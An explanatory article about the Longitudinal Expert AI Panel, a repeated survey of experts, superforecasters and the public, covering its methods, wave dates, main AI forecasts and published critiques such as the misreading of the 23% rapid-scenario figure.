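# The published survey waves of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP)

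## What is the LEAP panel, and when was each wave surveyed and published?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey in which AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the US public give numerical forecasts about the future of artificial intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years, with new questions roughly every month. Each round, called a wave, has five or six questions, usually on one theme, and its own survey dates and report.

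The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) works on forecasting methods and applies them to subjects such as AI, bioweapons and nuclear risk, according to its *About FRI* page. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the University of Pennsylvania psychologist known for research on forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a white paper by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest account of the panel. About half of its 23 authors are FRI staff, and most of the rest are university academics. The corresponding author is Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls funded the work.

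FRI wanted LEAP to improve on earlier surveys by including a wider set of experts, surveying the same people year after year, and asking questions whose answers could be checked later. Most earlier surveys polled people who publish at machine-learning conferences, did so only once, and paid the same whether the forecasts were good or bad. Some used questions worded so loosely that two people with opposite views could both claim to have been right.

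### Who is on the panel

At the launch in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts, counting everyone who had completed at least one of the first three surveys. They were 119 AI policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. FRI sought experts a policymaker would be likely to call: top-cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, contributors to leading models, and staff at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. Twenty of the industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

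The panel also includes 60 superforecasters. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency; the others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The third group is about 1,400 members of the US public. FRI recruited them largely from people who had worked hard on its earlier studies, then weighted their answers to match the US population on traits such as age, income, education and party. The weighting doesn't correct for their being more attentive than the average American.

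Most of the experts FRI approached never took part. Its lists held about 4,000 names across the four professions, and Murphy and colleagues count 280 people from those lists, or 7%, who completed a survey. (The 339 also include people whom other invitees had recommended.) People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, were over-represented in the first wave, at 28% of respondents compared with 14% of the target list. Employees of top AI labs were under-represented, at 8% compared with 18%. FRI corrects for this by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of expert and less to over-represented ones, and it counts each of the four professions as a quarter of the total. The correction barely changes the headline results, which is somewhat reassuring, but weighting can't correct for differences in outlook that the measured traits don't capture.

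Experts receive $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, while members of the public receive $8 per survey. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

### One question, from wording to published number

Wave 1 included a question about FrontierMath, a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. FRI asked panelists to forecast the highest accuracy any AI model would have achieved by 1 January 2026, 2028 and 2031. It gave them a description of the problems and told them that the best model had solved 19% as of April 2025.

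They also saw the rules FRI will use to settle the question. FRI will go by Epoch AI's published scores. If Epoch stops reporting, FRI will consult at least three outside specialists, and if Epoch changes the problem set, FRI will try to commission a run on the original one. Scores on a later, harder tier of problems don't count. Without these rules, a forecaster who had guessed low could argue in 2031 that the test had changed.

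For each date, panelists gave 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts, which are the values they thought the outcome had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Other questions asked for the probability of an event or a single best estimate. Panelists then wrote a rationale, a short explanation of their reasoning. Experts' rationales averaged 92 words.

FRI plans to pay prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that give panelists the best expected score when they answer honestly. For a yes-or-no question, the penalty is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone who says 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. For percentiles, the penalty also depends on the direction of the miss. A 25th percentile is meant to be a low estimate, so the penalty is larger for setting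 it too high than for setting it too low. If a panelist's 25th percentile for FrontierMath is 40% and the true score is 30%, the 10-point miss is weighted by three-quarters, for a penalty of 7.5. If the true score is 50%, the same miss is weighted by one-quarter, for a penalty of 2.5.

Some LEAP questions can't be checked against outside data. In Wave 1, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields in the rapid one. FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would pick each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality, and it will settle the question by polling them. The answers are therefore predictions about future survey responses, but are easy to misread as the chance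 that a scenario comes true. A blogger called titotal made this objection after the launch, and commenters under FRI's *Introducing LEAP* thanked FRI for revising both the post and the report. In later waves, FRI has also used the scenarios to ask for conditional forecasts, such as a death toll or a growth rate if progress by 2030 turns out to be slow or rapid.

Another Wave 1 question asks where AI will stand by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their impact on society. It will never resolve because FRI regards the answer as inherently subjective. FRI also dropped a Wave 3 question about AI in school classrooms from the analysis because panelists interpreted it in opposing ways.

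Once a survey closes, FRI calculates the median of the experts' 50th-percentile forecasts. Headlines usually report this figure, called the median expert forecast. For the scenario and Richter questions, FRI reports averages instead, because each person's probabilities have to add up to 100%. The results then go onto LEAP's website as a report. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) shows the usual layout: the survey dates and number of respondents, then for each question the background, the results by group, and a long comparison of the reasons that high and low forecasters gave. The first three waves also had the white paper and a launch post.

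From Wave 4 on, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has also summarised individual waves on Substack, starting with *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The posts are quick to read but leave out some of what is in the full reports. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects that the Wave 5 summary called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on AI beating a human forecasting benchmark but omitted a passage from the full report on how little some forecasters thought that would prove. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' work and helped FRI recruit them, but its side-by-side quotations support its complaint.

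### What a median leaves out

Suppose FRI asked five experts what share of US restaurants will use AI to take phone orders in 2030. The question and answers are invented.

| Expert | 25th percentile | 50th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| B | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| C | 12% | 20% | 35% |
| D | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| E | 50% | 70% | 85% |

The median expert forecast is 20%, which is C's. (In the real survey, the weights shift the midpoint a little.) The median doesn't show how much the experts disagree or how confident each of them is. It would still be 20% if E went from 70% to 95%. It would also be 20% if all five had written 20% and felt nearly sure of it, or if all five had written 20% but thought anything from 5% to 60% was plausible.

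FRI therefore also publishes measures of spread. In Wave 3, the median expert forecast for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 was 18%. A quarter of experts put their middle figure at 9% or lower and a quarter at 30% or higher, a range that reflects disagreement between experts. The typical expert's own low and high figures, which measure personal uncertainty, were 9% and 28%.

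To compare them, Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth probability curve to each expert's three figures and pool the curves. The variance of the pool, a measure of spread, is exactly the average variance of the individual curves plus the variance of their means. On the work-hours question, individual experts' uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 47%. Across all the questions that allowed the calculation, uncertainty accounted for 49% and disagreement for 51%. Panelists gave no figures below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, so the curves are guesses there, and the exact shares are less reliable than the broad finding that both parts are large.

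### The waves and their dates

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) released the first three waves together on 10 November 2025 and has released later waves one at a time. FRI's Wave 8 post, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), lists the recent subjects as robotics, the economic effects of AI, security and geopolitics, and AI research and development. AI research and development was the subject of Wave 4, so the list runs from newest to oldest, which implies that Wave 5 covered security and geopolitics, Wave 6 the economic effects of AI, and Wave 7 robotics. FRI's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* introduces a separate study of economists and AI experts that is easy to confuse with Wave 6.

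Two companion waves followed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers harms, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers benefits.

In the table, "about" marks a figure calculated from percentages. Dates given as a season, or with "before" or "after", are inferred from neighbouring waves or from events that a post mentions. A dash means that the sources named above do not give that detail.

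| Wave | Subject | Surveyed | Released | Respondents | Report or post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General AI progress | Summer 2025 | 10 Nov 2025 | About 1,760 in all | *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (white paper, Waves 1–3) |
| 2 | AI for science | 18 Aug – 15 Sep 2025 | 10 Nov 2025 | 277 experts, 58 superforecasters, 1,022 public | *Wave 2: AI for Science*; white paper |
| 3 | Adoption and social impact | Autumn 2025 | 10 Nov 2025 | About 263 experts, 56 superforecasters, 983 public | White paper |
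| 4 | AI research and development | 20 Nov – 20 Dec 2025 | After 20 Dec 2025 | – | *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* |
| 5 | Security and geopolitics | Winter 2025–26 | 23 Feb 2026 | – | Web report and Substack post |
| 6 | Economic effects | Early 2026 | Before 2 June 2026 | – | – |
| 7 | Robotics | Early 2026 | Before 2 June 2026 | – | – |
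| 8 | Timelines and long-term impact | 20 Apr – 11 May 2026 | 2 June 2026 | – | *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* |
| 9 | Major risks | 19 May – 10 June 2026 | After 12 June 2026 | – | *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* |
| 10 | Benefits | 16 June – 7 July 2026 | After 7 July 2026 | – | *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* |

The counts for Waves 1 and 3 are estimates. Murphy and colleagues write that expert completions fell 23% from Wave 1 to Wave 2 and 4% from Wave 2 to Wave 3. The first figure can't be right for experts alone, because a 23% fall to 277 implies 360 experts in Wave 1, more than the 339 who had ever taken part. Both percentages fit when applied to all three groups together, so the panel lost close to a quarter of its respondents after the first survey, then steadied. The available count for Wave 8 includes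 only the 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both that wave and Wave 1.

LEAP's "monthly" surveys were initially less frequent than that. Between Wave 2, which opened on 18 August 2025, and Wave 10, which opened on 16 June 2026, a new wave opened every 38 days on average. The average gap was 47 days across Waves 2 to 4, but Wave 9 opened 29 days after Wave 8, and Wave 10 opened 28 days after Wave 9. FRI has also cut the time it leaves each survey open from about four weeks to three. Wave 10 is the latest in the table, but at the recent pace FRI would have fielded several more by December 2026, so the list may well be incomplete.

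The wait for results has also shortened, at least for waves whose survey and publication dates are both known. Wave 2's forecasts were eight weeks old when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) released them, and some of Wave 1's were older. FRI published the Wave 8 post 22 days after that survey closed. Forecasts can become outdated even within a few weeks. Between the close of Wave 4 and the writing of its post, an OpenAI model scored 33% on a set of hard programming problems, the level the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030.

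## What did the first three waves report in November 2025?

In 2025, the panel's median expert expected AI's use in work, daily life and the power grid to grow several-fold by 2030, but expected much slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies predicted. The forecasts came from 18 questions, six in each wave.

### The 18 questions

- **Wave 1, general progress:** the top score on FrontierMath; driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips; job growth in white-collar, blue-collar and service occupations; the share of panelists who will pick the slow, moderate or rapid scenario in 2030; AI's place on the Technological Richter Scale in 2040; and, in free text, the main cognitive limitations of AI.
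- **Wave 2, science:** whether AI will solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem; the share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI; AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales; AI's share of US electricity; which cognitive limitations will still be serious in 2030; and, in free text, the main barriers to adopting AI.
- **Wave 3, adoption:** private investment in AI; the share of US work hours that generative AI assists; AI in school classrooms; the benchmark scores of the best open and closed models; daily use of AI for companionship; and which barriers will have slowed adoption by 2030.

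FRI used the free-text answers to write later questions. In Wave 1, panelists named limitations such as hallucination and poor long-term memory, and in Wave 2 FRI asked what share of the expert panel would still call each one serious at the end of 2030. Fifteen questions produced numerical results. The others were two free-text questions and a classroom question that FRI dropped.

### The main forecasts

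The table gives the median expert forecasts that Murphy et al. and LEAP's Wave 2 report emphasise. A dash means FRI didn't ask about 2040.

| Outcome | Baseline | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath problems solved by the best model | 19% (April 2025) | 75% | – |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% (late 2024) | 20% | – |
| Growth in white-collar jobs since January 2025 | Recent trend implies 6.8% by 2030 | 2% | – |
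| Chance that AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | One of seven solved (July 2025) | 20% | 60% |
| Papers in three sciences that engage with AI | 2–3% (2022) | About 30% | – |
| New US drug sales from AI-discovered drugs | 0% (2025) | 5% | 25% |
| US electricity used for AI | 1% (2024) | 7% | 12% |
| Global private investment in AI | $130 billion (2024) | $260 billion | – |
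| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% (November 2024); panelists saw 2% | 18% | – |
| US adults using AI for companionship daily | 6% (July 2025) | 15% | 30% |

The work-hours question has two baselines because the underlying study changed. Panelists saw a figure of 2% for September 2024, which FRI took from an early version of a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues use its midpoint, 4.1%. The 18% forecast is nine times the figure panelists saw, but a little over four times the updated one. The question was also confusing because FRI quoted a range of 1.3% to 5.4% and called 2% its average, although the midpoint is about 3.4%.

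The change matters most for the near-term forecasts. The medians were 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page that quotes FRI's results. A figure of 4% at the end of 2025 would mean that AI use had doubled in 15 months from the September 2024 figure of 2%, but had not grown from the November 2024 figure of 4.1%. Some panelists would probably have given higher numbers if they had seen the later estimate.

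FRI estimated the baseline for electricity itself because nobody publishes official figures for AI's share. The estimate covers only the power that specialised AI servers use. The median forecast for 2030, 7%, is about one and a half times what all US data centres used when FRI ran the survey. Experts with high forecasts cited the money that AI companies had committed to new data centres. Those with low forecasts expected problems with permits, transmission lines and cooling water to delay construction, and some thought companies would build abroad instead.

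The investment forecast is narrower than its name suggests, because it refers to an Our World in Data series that may miss listed companies' spending, internal research and data-centre construction. The 6% baseline for companionship comes from a poll that let respondents define "companionship" themselves, but FRI will accept polls that also mention emotional support, social interaction and simulated relationships. A poll that used the longer description might produce a higher figure even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

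The median forecast for driverless cars is close to a continuation of the trend. FRI got its 0.27% baseline by dividing about 36,000 daily rides with Waymo, then the only US company offering driverless rides, by roughly 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day. One expert noted that Waymo was more than doubling every year. Six doublings by late 2030 would raise the share to about 17% if the total number of trips stayed the same. Experts with lower forecasts argued that Waymo has to adapt its cars to each new city, so success in Phoenix won't carry over easily to New York or Boston.

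The mathematics forecasts were among the most divided. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. A quarter of experts put the chance that one would be solved with substantial help from AI by 2040 at 81% or more, and a quarter put it at 30% or less. Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one. One sceptic cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

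Many sceptics also argued that a solution by 2027 or 2030 was nearly impossible because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. They may have misread FRI's rule, which requires the institute to report that someone has found a solution but does not mention paying the prize. If humans found the solution with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

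Experts forecast that drugs discovered with recent AI techniques would bring in 5% of new drug sales in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Slow approvals explain much of the gap. FRI told panelists that a drug takes 10.5 years on average to get from its first human trials to approval. FRI counts only drugs approved in the year in question or the year before, and only those whose discovery relied on AI techniques developed after 2022. Even for 2040, a quarter of experts expected a share of 10% or less, and another quarter expected 50% or more.

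### How the groups compared

Murphy and colleagues contrast these forecasts with public statements by AI company leaders. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and in May he said unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected that Donald Trump's second term would see the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches humans across most tasks. When someone wrote online that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Elon Musk of xAI replied that the estimate was about right.

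The contrast is real, but the measurements aren't closely comparable, as Murphy and colleagues partly acknowledge. Amodei was talking about unemployment across the economy. FRI asked about the number of jobs in six white-collar occupations, with more than a third of those jobs in software development, and didn't ask how much of any change AI would cause. Murphy and colleagues also summarise the leaders as expecting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, but Hassabis said in August 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, or 2030 at the earliest.

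Murphy and colleagues compared the experts with the public on 68 forecasts from the 14 questions where a higher or lower answer clearly means more AI progress. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts and more in 21%, with no significant difference in the rest. For example, experts forecast that AI would assist 18% of work hours in 2030, while the public forecast 10%. Experts also gave AI a 63% chance of being at least a "technology of the century" on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040, compared with the public's 43%. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the scale again in Wave 8.

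Murphy and colleagues put the overall gap between experts and the public at 16%. They paired every expert with every member of the public, then subtracted the share of pairs in which the member of the public expected more progress from the share in which the expert did. Ignoring ties, the expert expected more progress in 58 of every 100 pairs and the member of the public in 42. The difference is modest, and the two groups' forecasts overlap heavily.

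Superforecasters were closer to the experts. They expected less progress than the experts in 26% of the forecasts and more in 4%, with no significant difference in 69%. The median superforecaster expected driverless cars to provide 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with the experts' 20%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of new drug sales in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

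Some of that apparent agreement comes from the small number of superforecasters. There were fewer than 60 of them, compared with about 1,000 members of the public, so a gap between them and the experts had to be larger to be statistically significant. For example, a 9-point gap between experts and the public on a forecast of 2027 drug sales was significant, while a 14-point gap between experts and superforecasters on another forecast for that year was not.

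The four expert professions gave similar forecasts, despite the common view that economists are sceptical about AI and industry employees are enthusiastic. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of professions on all 68 forecasts and found significant differences in 32 of the 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. The groups are small, so the comparisons may have missed moderate differences, but an expert's profession explains little of the disagreement on the panel.

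That disagreement accounts for about half the variance in expert forecasts overall, and individual experts' uncertainty accounts for the rest, but the split depends on how far ahead they are forecasting. For work hours, disagreement accounted for 35% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 47% for 2030. Among the public, disagreement accounted for 63% of the variance across all questions, so it was larger relative to individual uncertainty than it was among experts.

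### What does the 23% figure mean?

The most widely quoted and most disputed result from the launch comes from the question about FRI's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all jobs of up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no human freelancer can outperform AI, and it can compress years of research into months or less.

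The average expert predicted that 28% of the panel will pick the slow scenario in December 2030 and 23% the rapid one, which leaves 49% for moderate. The 23% is a predicted share of votes, not the probability of the rapid scenario, though Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that "the average expert thinks there is a 23% chance" of it.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. If it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway, because people will judge the same technology differently. Her best forecast of the share is the average of the two results, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

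(0.20 × 80%) + (0.80 × 15%) = 16% + 12% = 28%

She answers 28%, although she thinks the chance of rapid progress is 20%. Another expert might think the chance is 10%, but expect everyone to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. His answer is (0.10 × 100%) + (0.90 × 20%), which is also 28%. Anyone who read these answers as probabilities of rapid progress would overstate how likely both experts think it is and miss that she thinks it is twice as likely as he does.

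titotal notes that the best answer also depends on the scoring. FRI scores this question by squared error, which rewards forecasting the average. If it used absolute error, the first expert should answer 15%, the share she expects in the more likely case. A commenter under *Introducing LEAP* offered a simpler comparison with elections, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

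Few panelists are likely to have done this arithmetic. The question is three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and titotal reports that one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. If every panelist had given their own probability of rapid progress instead, the original 23% claim would have been right by accident. The panel probably gave a mixture of both kinds of answer, and nobody knows the proportions, so the figure can't be converted back into a probability.

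Another critic argued that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. In it, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, which forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect until 2032. This objection is weaker, because FRI asked for the best overall match, so panelists who expected even less progress could still choose the slow scenario. However, the 28% figure then doesn't show how little progress they expected.

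FRI's researchers defended asking panelists to forecast the panel's future votes. They argued that FRI can count votes even if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas it couldn't score forecasts against a disputed outcome. Ezra Karger also argued that the format separates panelists' own views from their forecasts of the group, so a panelist who would call any outcome "rapid" can still usefully predict how the others will vote.

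titotal accepted the case for questions that FRI can score, but replied that a single number can't separate a panelist's view of AI from their view of the panel. The suggested fix was to ask for both: each panelist's own probabilities for the three scenarios, and then a forecast of how the panel will vote. That would make a long survey longer, but it seems the better design. FRI already asks one question it never intends to score, about the Technological Richter Scale, so it could have done the same here.

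Karger also argued in the white paper's defence that each of its five main findings has several pieces of evidence, so a problem with one question has little effect. That holds for most of the findings, as titotal agreed. It's less convincing for the contrast with company leaders, which rests on three comparisons: the scenario question, the loosely matched job forecasts, and a Millennium Prize comparison whose implications Murphy and colleagues themselves call unclear. The job forecasts still show that the median expert didn't share Musk's view, but they are weak evidence of when experts expected AI to match human abilities.

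By early December 2025, FRI had revised the white paper and the launch post to present 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The old version had already spread. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a blogger who summarised the results that December, wrote that experts saw "only a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario, and an automatically generated summary under FRI's corrected post contained the same mistake.

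## What did the waves on research, security, the economy, robots, risks and benefits report?

After the first three waves, FRI asked less about how capable AI will become and more about its effects on companies, governments and people's lives. Panelists made their most dramatic forecasts, good and bad, when FRI told them to assume rapid AI progress by 2030.

### Wave 4: AI research and development

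Some experts think AI progress will speed up sharply once AI does much of the work of improving AI. The Forecasting Research Institute designed Wave 4 to collect forecasts of this process. Apart from one on a programming benchmark, the main questions addressed it indirectly, through the staffing and value of tech companies and the data centres they build.

At the top 15 tech companies, about 7% of new hires had a year's experience or less when FRI ran the survey, down from 15% in both 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected 7.8% in 2040 and the median superforecaster 10%, so neither expected a full recovery. Panelists disagreed about the cause. Some thought AI tools and contractors would let companies build their workforces around mid-level staff, while others blamed the wider economy.

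The top AI companies were worth $14.2 million per employee in late 2025. The median expert forecast $20 million for the end of 2030 and $32 million for the end of 2040, or growth of about 7% a year and then 5%. That doesn't look like runaway progress, but the median expert also gave a 25% chance of $21 million or more in 2026, which is already above the 2030 forecast.

FRI also asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median forecast was 2031 for the public, 2032 for the experts and 2033 for the superforecasters, and all three groups gave a 5% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. FRI compared these forecasts with Sam Altman's prediction of ten-person, billion-dollar companies "pretty soon", but those companies would be worth $100 million per employee, far less than the $2 billion or more that FRI's question requires.

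FRI asked about the capacity of "hyperscale" data centres, which draw at least 100 megawatts. The International Energy Agency put their total capacity in 2024 at 36 gigawatts. For 2030, the median expert forecast 92 gigawatts, the median superforecaster 86 and the public 83, all within the agency's range of 62 to 108. Panelists with similar forecasts often had very different reasons. Some saw the building boom and high company valuations as a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring.

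### Wave 5: security and geopolitics

Wave 5 was about security and geopolitics, but its most disputed result concerns forecasting. FRI runs ForecastBench, which tests how accurately AI systems predict real events and compares their forecasts with those FRI collected from superforecasters in 2024. FRI asked panelists when AI would beat the superforecasters' 2024 results. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

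Good Judgment accused FRI of leaving forecasters' doubts about the test out of its blog post. In the full report, FRI noted that many forecasters thought AI was good at questions with plenty of data, such as weather, sports and finance, but weak on geopolitics. Others thought the fixed 2024 baseline and AI's repeated attempts made the test too easy. A superforecaster could therefore expect AI to win by 2028 but think the win would mean little.

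The worry about repeated attempts is that an AI system could eventually win by luck. Suppose 20 AI systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, but each has a 5% chance of beating them. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One superforecaster disagreed that the bar was low, predicting that the last stretch of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI.

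Good Judgment's complaint is a little overstated, since the passage it quotes from the blog post does mention that people debate the significance of an AI win. But the complaint is fair, because FRI left out the reasons, which were the most interesting part.

AI caught up with superforecasters faster than any of the three medians implied. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the lead had probably gone.

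ForecastBench has "dataset" questions, which FRI generates automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market" questions, which FRI takes from forecasting sites. AI systems matched superforecasters on the dataset questions in May 2026. In July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions, which often need more judgement about one-off events.

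Across both kinds of question, FRI could not statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, which means that a gap at least as large as the one FRI observed would appear about 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate, because a small but real gap could also produce them. FRI described the results as closer to parity than to an AI lead.

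Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that FRI had compared the newest AI with superforecasters who worked largely alone in 2024 and barely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. It also argued that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are dataset questions. It pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given, so the model may mostly have copied them.

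The strongest of these objections is the one to the baseline, and FRI partly accepts it. FRI warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The copying objection is about an older model, and FRI hasn't shown whether it applies to the current leaders.

Good Judgment preferred the evidence from Metaculus, where professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment said the professionals had won there "by a large margin", which was true in mid-2025 but not in 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead over a team of the ten best bots fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer lead was far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the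 ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

This makes FRI's finding more believable, because the Metaculus comparison doesn't depend on a two-year-old baseline. Parity falls slightly short of the win whose date panelists were asked to predict, but the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 no longer looks early.

### Waves 6 and 7: the economy and robots

The Forecasting Research Institute gives no forecasts from either wave in its Wave 8 post. Its separate study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, covers some of the same topics with a different sample. For that study, the institute and its co-authors surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

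The economists expected AI to improve substantially without changing the economy much. On average, they gave a 47% chance that the moderate scenario would best match the world in 2030 and a 14% chance that the rapid one would. But their median forecast for annual US growth was 2.5%, slightly above the roughly 2% that government agencies and private forecasters typically project.

Economists who expected modest growth often argued that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that companies still need time to build power plants and reorganise their work around AI. Some also expected an ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration to cancel out part of AI's benefit. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts put more weight on AI making scientific breakthroughs, which they thought would outweigh those problems.

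Assuming rapid progress, the median economist forecast 3.5% annual growth in 2050. (The abstract of the Forecasting Research Institute's paper gives around 4% for experts.) With compounding, growth of 3.5% rather than the 2.5% forecast would make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050. Economists were very unsure about growth in this scenario, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%.

The economists expected workers to see less of the gain. In the rapid scenario, the median economist forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. AI would account for about half of that drop, or 10 million jobs. The richest 10% of Americans would hold 80% of the country's wealth, a share they last held in 1939.

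Support for retraining was the most popular of six possible policy responses among economists. About 72% favoured it, but they saw only a 10% chance that the government would adopt it. Economists differed most from the public over a job guarantee, which 57% of the public and 14% of economists supported.

The economists' 14% for rapid progress isn't comparable with the 23% from Wave 1, which is a predicted share of votes. The growth forecasts from Wave 10 are a better way to compare the economists with LEAP's experts.

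In the study's moderate scenario, robots can find their way around homes and do basic tasks, and in the rapid one they can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave the two scenarios a combined 61% chance, AI experts 62%, the public 59% and superforecasters 55%. Respondents were judging which scenario would fit best overall, so these percentages aren't forecasts about robots. Someone could choose the moderate scenario for its software and still expect robots to be less capable than it describes.

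### Wave 9: major risks

The Forecasting Research Institute first asked whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. The threshold is low enough that a single airliner crash could meet it. Panelists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military AI.

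Assuming such an event happens, experts gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying that 50% by the 62% chance that it happens at all gives a rough overall chance of 31% by 2035.

FRI defined a global catastrophe far more strictly, as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table shows the median expert's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. The figures without an assumption about progress come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

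| By the end of | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5 |

FRI summarised the difference between slow and rapid progress as "roughly 5x". That's right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than 12. The 2030 ratio is the least reliable because the median for slow progress is so small. If that median had been 0.2% instead of 0.08%, the ratio would have been 5 there too. The gap is smallest in 2030, at less than one percentage point, and largest in 2100, at eight.

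Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would ever become that large. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

FRI also asked about catastrophes from any cause. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15%. FRI then calculated what share of the total risk each expert attributed to AI, and the median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Experts who attributed a high share to AI thought it would play some part in almost any future catastrophe. Those who attributed a low share thought the main non-AI dangers would remain serious.

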